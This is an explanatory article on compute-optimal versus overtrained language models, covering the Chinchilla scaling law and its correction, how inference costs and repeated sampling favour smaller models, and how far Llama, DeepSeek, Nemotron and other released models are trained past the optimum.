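# Compute-optimal and overtrained language models: what the choice means for safety

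## What are compute-optimal and overtrained models?

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size, and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. With a fixed amount of computation for training, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. A model is compute-optimal if its N and D give the best performance possible for that amount of computation. It is overtrained if it was trained on far more text than is compute-optimal for its size. Developers overtrain models on purpose, mostly because smaller models are cheaper to run.

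The choice matters for safety because it can produce models of similar ability that differ greatly in size and in how much text they were trained on. Size affects who can store and run a model, and how the cost of monitoring it compares with the cost of running it. The amount of text may affect what a model memorizes and how it responds to later training. Rules that single out powerful models by their training computation use the total, regardless of how the developer divided it between model size and amount of text.

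### Where 6ND and 2N come from

Training starts with pretraining, the long main stage, in which the model processes text and assigns a probability to each possible next token at every position. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason and refuse harmful requests. The arithmetic below covers only pretraining.

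The standard measure of success in pretraining is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. A lower loss is better. At a loss of 1.93, the geometric mean of those probabilities is about 14.5 percent.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run uses, and inference compute is the number that the finished model uses when it runs. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave the estimates that the field still uses for both. To process one token, a model multiplies nearly every parameter by a number and adds the product to a running sum. This forward pass takes about 2N operations for a model with N parameters. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. The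 backward pass needs two matrix multiplications at each layer where the forward pass needs one, so it takes about 4N operations. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for a run over D tokens.

Both figures leave out the compute for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. This compute grows with the length of the text. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, it equals 2N when the number of tokens in the text is twelve times the model's width, which is about 98,000 tokens for a model 8,192 numbers wide. The omission is small at ordinary lengths, but 2N is an underestimate for very long documents. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correction shrinks as models grow.

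### The loss law and its optimum

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to their final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. The constants E, A, B, α and β come from the fit.

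A budget C fixes the product of N and D, because C = 6ND. So D = C/(6N), and the loss depends on N alone:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the size penalty falls and the data penalty rises, since each added parameter leaves less compute for text. The lowest point lies where the derivative is zero. Setting it to zero and multiplying through by N gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

In words, at the best split one percent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as one percent more text. Solving for the two quantities, with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)):

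best N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

best D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

If α and β are nearly equal, both outer exponents are close to one half. Model size and the amount of training text then each grow roughly with the square root of the compute budget, so the ratio D/N stays about the same at every scale. This is why a single number of tokens per parameter can serve as a rule. That number depends on all the constants except E.

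### Kaplan, Chinchilla and the refit

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had reached a different answer two years earlier. They found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, and the best amount of training text only as C^0.27. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this implies that a developer with ten times the budget should build a model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Large models of the time fit that pattern. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

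Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the size exponent in three ways. Training each size for several durations and picking the best model at every budget gave 0.50. Finding the best size at each of nine fixed budgets gave 0.49, and fitting the formula above gave 0.46. All three imply that size and text should grow at nearly the same rate. They then tested this conclusion at Gopher's budget with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0. The test compared only two large runs, but Chinchilla did better on nearly every task, as predicted.

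Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their result and Kaplan's to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the parameter updates shrink over a training run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule length for every model, so the losses they measured partway through a run were worse than they would have been in a run planned to end there. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) pointed to how the two teams counted parameters. Kaplan's team left out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, while the Chinchilla team included them. Leaving them out changes the slope of the scaling trend because embeddings make up a larger share of the parameters in small models. The smallest model trained for *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) has 5.2 million parameters,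 of which Kaplan's method counts 0.33 million. At 900 million parameters, the method's count is only 8 percent too low.

The Chinchilla paper had a flaw of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that its fitted formula recommends about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the paper's other two methods and the 20 that Chinchilla itself received. They recovered 245 of the training runs from the colored dots in a published figure, dropped five outliers and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as the Chinchilla team confirmed, and rounding in the published constants had made matters worse. The corrected law is

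L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With these constants, the formulas put the optimum for Chinchilla's compute budget at 73 billion parameters and 18 training tokens per parameter. Increasing the budget a thousandfold lowers the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters by only a sixth.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper do not match the model shapes listed beside them. The counts can be interpreted in three ways, which differ by up to 15.2 percent, but all three give a recommended ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers then deliberately altered the counts. Multiplying every count by a constant changes the recommended ratio but keeps it the same across compute budgets. Adding a constant to every count makes the ratio vary with the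 budget, and leaving out embeddings is roughly an error of this kind. The analysis reuses the recovered Chinchilla runs, so it shows that the conclusion holds despite bookkeeping errors, but not that another dataset would give the same ratio.

Datasets other than Chinchilla's often don't give an optimum of 20 tokens per parameter. The optimum also depends on how the tokenizer splits text. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) trained 988 models with tokens of different average lengths and found that the optimum stayed constant when measured in bytes of text per parameter, at about 60 in its setting. That is 13 tokens per parameter with a tokenizer that averages 4.57 bytes per token, and 10 with one that averages 6.16. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that the best ratio falls with compute on one set of runs and rises on another.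 Even on the recovered Chinchilla data, Besiroglu and colleagues could narrow the ratio only to between 4 and 40 for budgets of 10^26 FLOP or more. Twenty is therefore a usable convention, but a model trained on 30 tokens per parameter hardly counts as overtrained, while one trained on 400 does.

### What a smaller model costs at the same loss

The refitted law predicts how much more training compute a smaller model needs to reach the same loss. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size penalty is 0.0815 and the data penalty is 0.0752, which together with E make a loss of 1.974. Halving the parameters multiplies the size penalty by 2^0.3478, or 1.27, which raises it to 0.1037. To keep the loss the same, the data penalty has to fall to 0.0530, which takes 2.6 times as much text. With half the parameters and 2.6 times the text, training takes 1.3 times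 as much compute.

| Parameters | Tokens needed | Tokens per parameter | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 1.3 times |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | about 1,680 | 5.2 times |
| 10.7 billion or fewer | no amount suffices | – | – |

Halving the model's size takes little extra compute because the loss is nearly flat around the optimum. A second halving takes much more, because the size penalty then uses up most of the allowance. At 10.7 billion parameters, the size penalty equals the entire original allowance of 0.157, so a smaller model could not match the original model's loss, however much data it was trained on.

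These numbers are extrapolations, because every row of the table needs more text than any run used to fit the scaling law. The recovered runs that Videau and colleagues list stop at 16.2 billion parameters and 318 billion tokens. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) report in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that the Chinchilla runs ranged from 0.036 to 341 tokens per parameter. That range is unusually wide for a study of this kind, and it includes the ratio for the 35-billion-parameter model but not the ratio for the 17.5-billion-parameter one.

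The constants are uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues also report a fit that keeps the five outliers. With those constants, the same calculation shows that halving the model's size takes about 3 times the compute. The minimum size rises to 22 billion parameters, which makes quartering impossible. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, studied this problem on four published sets of training runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data. They searched for constants that fit each set at least as well as those from the standard procedure, then extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute in the set. The resulting forecasts of the compute needed for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

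The general pattern is more reliable than the exact figures. Videau and colleagues proposed a rival law in which model size and the amount of training text interact, and it also limits how much a model of any fixed size can improve with more text. A slightly smaller model needs only a little extra training to compensate for its size, further reductions require steeply more, and at some point extra text stops helping. We can't determine from the 2022 runs where that point lies for a current model, which has better data and training methods.

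### The same budget, or the same capability

A second example fixes the compute budget at 10^25 FLOP instead of fixing the loss. If a model is trained on r tokens per parameter, then C = 6rN², so N is the square root of C/(6r). At 20 tokens per parameter, this gives about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used a different method and projected almost the same compute-optimal model for this budget, with 280 billion parameters and 5.9 trillion tokens. At 400 tokens per parameter, the same budget gives about 65 billion parameters and 26 trillion tokens.

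The refitted law predicts a loss of 1.912 for the large model and 1.927 for the small one. The small model gives the right token a probability of 14.6 percent, compared with 14.8 percent for the large one, and uses less than a quarter of the compute per token. The 0.8 percent gap in loss is about the size of the law's own errors. When Videau and colleagues held back the longest runs in the Chinchilla data and predicted them from the rest, the law's predictions were off by 0.6 percent on average. On another dataset, they were off by several percent where model size and amount of training text were most out of balance. So the small model is probably a little worse, but the law isn't accurate enough to show reliably by how much.

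These two models have the same training compute, but discussions of overtraining often shift to comparing models of the same capability. The compute-optimal model that matches the small model's loss of 1.927 has about 190 billion parameters, rather than 290 billion, and takes less than half as much compute to train.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Loss | Inference compute per token |
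|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtrained | 65 billion | 26 trillion | 10^25 | 1.927 | 1.3 × 10^11 |
| Compute-optimal, same budget | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 10^25 | 1.912 | 5.8 × 10^11 |
| Compute-optimal, same loss | 190 billion | 3.8 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 | 1.927 | 3.8 × 10^11 |

At equal training compute, the overtrained model is 4.5 times smaller than the compute-optimal one, slightly weaker, and trained on 4.5 times as much text. At equal capability, it is 2.9 times smaller, was trained on 6.8 times as much text, and took 2.3 times the compute to train. Whether overtraining makes a model safer or more dangerous can depend on which comparison is used. For instance, a rule with a threshold at 5 × 10^24 FLOP would treat the two models in the first comparison alike, but in the second it would apply only to the overtrained model, even though both are equally capable.

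Many experiments match neither description because they train a model of one size and compare early versions with later ones. The later version has had more compute and is also more capable, so a difference between the two may come from the higher ratio of training text to parameters or from the greater capability. Even equal loss is only a proxy for equal capability, since loss measures how well a model predicts ordinary text before any post-training.

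### Overtraining is not overfitting

Overtraining, in the sense used here, is different from overfitting. An overfitted model has fitted the peculiarities of its training text so closely that it does worse on new text. Overtraining makes a model better at predicting new text, though the gains shrink as the run goes on. In the loss law, more tokens always lower the loss. The Chinchilla runs all used less than one pass over the available text, as Hoffmann and colleagues note, so almost no text was repeated and the models had little chance to overfit.

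Overfitting is mainly a risk for large models trained on little text, the opposite of overtrained models. Kaplan and colleagues found that the penalty depends on N^0.74/D, so a model eight times larger needs about five times the data to avoid it. An overtrained model can still overfit, however. Training at 400 tokens per parameter requires a great deal of text, and if a developer runs out of fresh material and repeats the old many times, the conditions under which the law holds are no longer met.

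### Active and total parameters

So far N has had a single meaning because the models were dense, meaning they use every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides some of its layers into many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. Such a model has two parameter counts. Its active parameters are those used for any one token, and they determine the compute, which is estimated as 6 × active parameters × D for training and 2 × active parameters per token for inference. Its total parameters are all those an operator has to store, and they determine how much memory the model needs and how much data a thief would have to copy.

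The ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on whether we count total or active parameters. For example, a model with 400 billion total parameters and 40 billion active ones, trained on 16 trillion tokens, would have 40 training tokens per total parameter, which is close to the compute-optimal convention, and 400 per active parameter, which is far above it. The formula above doesn't directly apply to either ratio, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to dense models. A model called "small" because it has few active parameters can take little compute to run but still be hard to store.

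## Why do developers overtrain, and how far do they go?

A developer trains a model once, but a popular model then processes text for months or years, using about 2N operations per token, where N is its number of parameters. The compute-optimal size minimizes only training compute. If enough people will use the model, a smaller one given extra training to reach the same quality can use less compute overall.

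### Adding the cost of use

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, put the two bills into one sum. If a model will process D_inf tokens over its lifetime, counting both prompts and answers, its total compute is

6ND + 2N × D_inf

Hoffmann and colleagues had fixed the compute and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana and colleagues fixed the loss and looked for the N and D that reach it with the least total compute. No general formula gives the answer, so they solved for it numerically, but the condition at the optimum is simple. When only training counts, the best split is where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. With use included, the condition becomes

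αA/N^α = (1 + D_inf/(3D)) × βB/D^β

Adding one percent more parameters now increases both training and inference compute, while adding one percent more text increases only training compute. The extra parameters therefore have to lower the loss by more than the extra text would. If the model will process far fewer tokens in use than in training, the factor in brackets is close to 1 and the compute-optimal model is still the right choice. If it will process three times as many tokens in use as in training, the factor is 2.

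Sardana and colleagues calculate that a developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model, and expects its model to process 10 trillion tokens, should train a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text. That is about 325 tokens per parameter, and it saves 28 percent of the total compute. They used the original Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues corrected. Their 70-billion-parameter "Chinchilla-style" model gets 4.26 trillion tokens, or 61 per parameter, so they measured the savings against models that were already somewhat overtrained by the 20-token rule.

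### When the extra training pays for itself

Under the refitted constants, a half-sized equivalent of the 70-billion-parameter model needs 3.6 trillion training tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, which takes about 1.8 × 10^23 more operations. In use, the smaller model saves 7 × 10^10 operations on every token, so it breaks even after about 2.5 trillion tokens. A service that handles 10 billion tokens a day reaches that point in a little over eight months.

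At exactly that volume, a 50-billion-parameter model trained on 2.1 trillion tokens would match both models' predicted loss with 7 percent less total compute. Halving the parameters again is much harder to justify, because the 17.5-billion-parameter model needs 29 trillion training tokens and uses less total compute than the 35-billion one only after about 65 trillion tokens of use. All these figures depend on the fitted constants. If the fit includes the five outliers in the Chinchilla data, the first break-even point rises from 2.5 trillion tokens to about 17 trillion.

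The number of operations is also a poor measure of cost. Chips typically reach 40 to 60 percent of their peak speed in training. A model generates an answer one token at a time, and the chip mostly waits for data from memory, so its utilization can fall to about 1 percent. Sardana and colleagues repeated their analysis with 50 percent utilization for training and for reading prompts, and 1 percent for generating answers. If every operation used to generate an answer costs 50 times as much as a training operation, halving the size of the 70-billion-parameter model pays off after only 50 billion tokens of output. Services that process many requests together use their chips more efficiently than that, so a busy service probably breaks even somewhere between 50 billion and 2.5 trillion tokens.

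Their main advice is that developers who expect about a billion requests should train smaller models for longer, and it rests mostly on this cost analysis. They assumed that each request has 70 tokens of input and 215 of output, so a billion requests come to only 285 billion tokens. They calculated that at 1.5 billion requests, replacing a 30-billion-parameter model with a 16-billion-parameter one trained on 3.35 trillion tokens cuts costs by 17 percent. For a model that matches the quality of a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and processes 2 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla-style design uses only 1.3 percent more compute than the best alternative but costs 36 percent more. At 35 billion requests, the cheapest design has 21.5 billion parameters and 27 trillion training tokens, or about 1,260 tokens per parameter.

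The calculation assumes that a developer can forecast demand before training and that demand doesn't depend on the model's size. A smaller model answers faster, which may attract more use and strengthen the case for it. For some models, hardware determines the size, so the developer never makes this trade. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes one with 0.9 billion parameters meant for phones. Once a phone's memory has fixed N, the only way to improve the model is more or better training, and the 20-token rule doesn't help.

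### Whether more text keeps helping

All of this assumes that a small model keeps improving at ratios of tokens to parameters far above those in most scaling studies. To test this, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on web text and code, without repeating any data. The ratios ranged from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, but only the smallest model reached 10,000. The 370-million-parameter model stopped at 1,000, the 2.5-billion model stopped at 500, and the 6-billion model had a single run at 20. As the ratio increased, loss kept falling and average scores on a broad set of language, knowledge and reasoning tests kept rising, though each further reduction in loss took many more tokens.

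They took this as evidence against Harm de Vries's suggestion that a model below roughly 30 percent of the compute-optimal size can never catch up, however long it trains. But the lack of a plateau shows only that extra text still helps, which doesn't mean it can make up for any reduction in size. Under the loss law, too, extra text always lowers the loss, yet a model below a certain size never matches the compute-optimal one.

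A forecast for a long run overestimates the benefit of extra text if it is based only on ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters. Sardana and colleagues first fitted the loss law to their runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, then added the longer runs in steps. As they included more extreme ratios, the fitted curves became flatter, and the estimate of E, the irreducible part of the loss, rose from 0.17 to 1.45. None of the fits matched the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well, which suggests that the formula is too simple for such runs and that better constants would not fix it.

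An error in this direction means the half-sized model needs more than 3.6 trillion tokens to match the original and takes longer to break even. The effect should be small at 104 tokens per parameter and could be large at 1,680.

### Many attempts from a small model

An operator can also use the savings from a small model to make more attempts. In repeated sampling, the model answers the same question several times, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If the model has probability p of getting a question right on each attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a small model is right 5 percent of the time and a large one 30 percent. If the large model gets one attempt and the small one gets 27, the small one produces at least one right answer 75 percent of the time.

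Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked how a developer should train a model that people will use this way. They set a limit for training, 6ND ≤ C_train, and a limit for use, 2Nk ≤ C_inf, where C_inf is the compute for one token position across all the attempts. Using all of C_inf allows k = C_inf/(2N) attempts, so a model a tenth of the size gets ten times as many. A smaller model only saves money in Sardana and colleagues' calculation, but here it also gets better results from the same compute, as long as each attempt isn't too much worse.

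The paper models the effect of k in two ways. One adds a term G/k^γ to the loss law, which shrinks as the number of attempts grows. The other predicts pass@k directly and allows for questions of unequal difficulty. Ignoring those differences and putting a model's average accuracy into the formula above overstates the gain, because more attempts do little for questions the model almost never gets right and nothing for those it always gets right.

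The data came from 106 checkpoints (saved versions of models) with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Porian and colleagues had trained 85 of them for their study of scaling laws, and Roberts and colleagues trained the other 21 at higher ratios of text to parameters. When fitted only to the first 85, the loss-based method predicted those 21 with an average relative error of 2.8 percent, and the accuracy-based method with 8.4 percent. Both methods were somewhat too optimistic, which is the direction of error Sardana and colleagues had warned about.

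They then compared real checkpoints at a training budget of 2.56 × 10^19 operations and a use budget of 2 × 10^9. The use budget allows about 27 attempts from a model with 37 million parameters, two from one with 455 million and one from one with 901 million. The smallest model, which was overtrained, scored highest on all eight tasks. The table gives some of the pass@k scores, including two from a later test with fine-tuned models.

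| Task | Best overtrained model | Chinchilla-optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 49.9% (37 million parameters) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Simple reasoning, synthetic questions | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Simple knowledge, synthetic questions | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| SciQ (science questions) | 1.2% (37 million) | 0.22% (611 million) |
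| SciQ, fine-tuned on questions and answers | 56.1% (149 million) | 29.0% (901 million) |
| SciQ, fine-tuned on answers only | 66.8% (84 million) | 57.6% (347 million) |

At this budget, the 37-million-parameter model would have had more than 3,000 training tokens per parameter. On five of the eight tasks, the baseline is the 901-million-parameter model, the largest in the set, which could have had only about 5 tokens per parameter at the same budget. A developer following the 20-token rule would have trained a model half that size and had two attempts instead of one. Some of the larger gaps may therefore come from an undertrained baseline. The LAMBADA comparison doesn't have this problem, since its baseline had about 21 tokens per parameter.

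For the fine-tuned rows, Roberts and colleagues trained every checkpoint further on three question-answering datasets and repeated the comparison. Overtrained models again did better on all three. The recommended ratio fell somewhat, which they relate to earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune, but it stayed far above 20. Because this was narrow training on quiz questions, the results provide little evidence about the long reinforcement learning that produces a reasoning model, and no evidence about whether a model learns to refuse harmful requests.

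The largest of these models is tiny by commercial standards. Roberts and colleagues extended their curves to training budgets of 10^25 operations and predicted that the best models at that scale would also be far smaller and far more overtrained than Hoffmann and colleagues' rule implies. That budget is nearly 400,000 times that of their largest run, so the direction of the forecast is more credible than any particular ratio.

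A more basic limit is that pass@k counts a success whenever at least one answer is right, even if nobody can tell which. The result is therefore strongest where checking is easy and automatic, as with code that has good tests or a proof that a computer can check, because the operator can find the right answer among 27. For medical advice or a summary of a contract, 26 wrong answers and one right one may be worse than a single answer from the larger model. The compute formula also leaves out checking the answers, reading the prompt and relating each token to the earlier ones.

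### How far released models go

Overtraining increased quickly in Meta's Llama models, from 143 tokens per parameter to 1,875 in fourteen months. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA of February 2023 on 1 trillion tokens, its successor Llama 2 on 2 trillion, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 of April 2024 on 15 trillion. Llama 2's ratio of about 290 tokens per parameter is about 14 times the recommended 20, not about 290 times, as Roberts and colleagues state.

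By a rough estimate from the refitted loss law, a compute-optimal model with the same predicted loss as Llama 3 8B would have about 34 billion parameters, train on 640 billion tokens, and use less than a fifth of the training compute. Llama 3 8B takes less compute to run than that larger model, and the savings would offset Meta's extra training compute after about 11 trillion tokens of use. But its ratio of 1,875 training tokens per parameter is well outside the range of the Chinchilla runs. If extra text reduces loss less at that ratio than the law predicts, the equivalent model is smaller and the break-even point is later.

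Three months after Llama 3 8B, Meta released Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. It was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter, according to data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. That is only about twice the conventional optimum, whereas Llama 3 8B is heavily overtrained on almost the same amount of text. Developers often assemble one large body of text and use it for every model in a family, so the degree of overtraining varies with model size. In an extreme case, the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, an online table of open-weight models, lists 36 trillion tokens for each of Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. That comes to about 150 tokens per total parameter for the largest and 60,000 for the smallest, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

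A mixture-of-experts model has two ratios. The table adds several such models to the two from Meta. Except for GLM-5, the token counts for 2026 come from the developers' reports: *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) by the chip maker NVIDIA, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and *K2-Horizon*. The figures for GLM-5 come from the *synthetic pretraining tracker*. *Kimi K2* (2025) is the report on an earlier model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The ratios are calculated from these figures.

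| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 1,875 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 16 | 484 |
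| GLM-5 (2026) | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 38 | 713 |
| Nemotron 3 Super (2026) | 120 billion | 12 billion | 25 trillion | 208 | 2,083 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | 550 billion | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 36 | 364 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 113 | 2,462 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 21 | 673 |
| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B (2026) | 37 billion | 4.7 billion | 21.9 trillion | 585 | 4,700 |
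| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B (2026) | 379 billion | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 40 | 640 |

Every mixture-of-experts model here is trained far past the optimum for a dense model if we count only active parameters, but the biggest ones look almost compute-optimal if we count total parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 21 tokens per total parameter, close to Chinchilla's ratio in 2022. In the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, every model with more than 300 billion total parameters and a disclosed token count was trained on between 7 and 65 tokens per total parameter.

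It isn't settled whether tokens per active parameter or tokens per total parameter is the better guide to how a model behaves. *K2-Horizon* compares a dense 32-billion-parameter model with the 36B-A4B mixture-of-experts model, which was trained on identical data with the same settings. The two are nearly the same total size, but the mixture-of-experts model uses about a seventh as many parameters for each token. The dense model had a modestly lower loss throughout, and near the end of pretraining it led by only 1.2 to 3.7 points on four standard tests. The mixture-of-experts model is about seven times as overtrained as the dense one by active parameters, but the two are about equally overtrained by total parameters, which better matches their similar performance. The mixture-of-experts model also has some new components in its attention layers, so the comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the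 effect of using fewer active parameters.

This ambiguity affects the best-known estimate of the trend. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models had roughly 400 training tokens per active parameter, about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Part of this growth comes from longer training, but part must come from the move to mixture-of-experts designs, which reduces the number of active parameters even if a developer adds no training data. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 400 training tokens per active parameter but only 22 per total parameter.

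If the trend had continued, a typical model of mid-2026 would be trained on more than 1,200 tokens per active parameter. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Nemotron 3 Super are well above that, while the larger models in the table, at 364 to 713, are well below it. A dozen models are too few to show whether the trend has slowed, but the smaller ones clearly have the extreme ratios.

Some developers still start from the training budget. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 519 billion total and 33 billion active parameters, built in about four months for a project funded by the Korean government. Its developers estimated how many operations they could run in that time, then chose the model's size and the number of training tokens to fit. When the deadline and the number of chips are fixed, making the model cheaper to use later matters less.

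### What closed developers leave out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the parameter counts or training token counts of their leading closed models, so outsiders can't calculate their ratios of tokens to parameters. Epoch AI's trend covers only open-weight models. Closed developers have the same reasons to overtrain, and perhaps stronger ones because they have more users, but these incentives are only indirect evidence that they do.

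Prices don't reveal the sizes either. *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, The Decoder's news report on the release of DeepSeek-V4, lists the Pro model at 3.48 dollars per million output tokens and Flash at 0.28. Pro costs about 12 times as much as Flash but has only about 4 times as many active parameters and 6 times as many in total. If price isn't proportional to size even within one company's range, we can't use it to work out the size of a competitor's model, whose costs and margins are unknown.

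Open weights aren't always enough to determine how far a model was overtrained. Anyone can count a downloaded model's parameters, but the amount of training text is known only if the developer discloses it. The *synthetic pretraining tracker* lists the token counts for Grok-1, Mistral Large 2 and several other open-weight models as undisclosed. Epoch AI has figures for Grok-1 and Mistral Large 2, but marks its compute estimate for Grok-1 as speculative. DeepSeek reports how many tokens it used but, as The Decoder notes, doesn't name its datasets.

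### Distillation, the other way to a small capable model

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns from the one token that came next in the text. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a more capable "teacher". The teacher can supply a probability for every possible next token, so the student learns how plausible the alternatives were as well as which token was right. A looser form of distillation needs only text that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher assesses each token, so the corrections address mistakes the student actually makes.

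In distillation, the usual 6ND estimate of the student's training compute leaves out the compute used to train the teacher and to run it. If a teacher ten times the student's size N processes all the training text, it uses 20N operations per token, over three times what the student's own training takes. In their work on distillation scaling laws, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues found that distillation beats ordinary training, up to a compute level that rises with the student's size, if a suitable teacher already exists or will teach many students. A developer who would have to train a teacher for a single student usually does better with ordinary training. Large laboratories tend to have a bigger model already, so distillation often lets them make a small one with less compute.

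Developers commonly distill and overtrain the same model. According to *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), Google pretrained its Gemma 3 models by distillation and used 12 trillion tokens for the 12-billion-parameter version. That is 1,000 tokens per parameter. If this model does unusually well for its size, or behaves unusually in a safety test, we can't tell from the published model alone whether distillation or overtraining was responsible.

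Models also differ in their later training stages. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA trained more than ten specialized teachers and combined their skills in one model by on-policy distillation. The *K2-Horizon* team finished its 0.9-billion-parameter model with distillation from several teachers, but finished the 3.7- and 7-billion ones with ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations and a short correction for repetitive loops. Differences between the smallest model and the larger two may therefore come from the training method as well as the size. The choice of method can also affect some abilities more than others, as *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) reports for distillation.

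The content of the training text matters as well as its amount. NVIDIA took a version of a smaller model, Nemotron 3 Nano, that had already been trained on 14.9 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, less than 1 percent more, from a mix that included new legal data. Its average score on a set of legal tasks rose from 64.6 to 74.7, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*. Two models with nearly the same ratio of training tokens to parameters can therefore differ by ten points on a test because of the data used at the end of training.

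Comparisons between unrelated releases are therefore weak evidence about overtraining. Checkpoints saved during a single run are better evidence, because the architecture and data sources stay the same while the number of tokens grows. *K2-Horizon* provides 36 to 70 checkpoints for each of its six models, covering every stage of training. For five of the six, the team kept the learning rate constant during pretraining, so early checkpoints aren't disadvantaged by a schedule planned for a longer run. The problem remains that later checkpoints are more capable as well as more overtrained.

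### The supply of text

Sardana and colleagues assumed that a developer is limited only by compute and has all the text it needs. That assumption is harder to defend at current ratios of tokens to parameters. Their cheapest design for matching the quality of a 70-billion-parameter model under heavy use calls for 27 trillion training tokens. That is nearly as many as GLM-5 was trained on, though GLM-5 has roughly 35 times as many total parameters as their design. Most of the largest recent runs used between 15 and 40 trillion tokens.

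Developers are already filling the gap with text written by models. The *K2-Horizon* team generated about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining, and its longest runs used 22 trillion tokens in total. The *synthetic pretraining tracker* lists over 8 trillion synthetic tokens in the dataset for Trinity Large, which the company Arcee trained on 17 trillion tokens. Training on text from other models is partly distillation, which makes the two routes to a small capable model even harder to distinguish. The alternative is to repeat existing text, which has its own problems.

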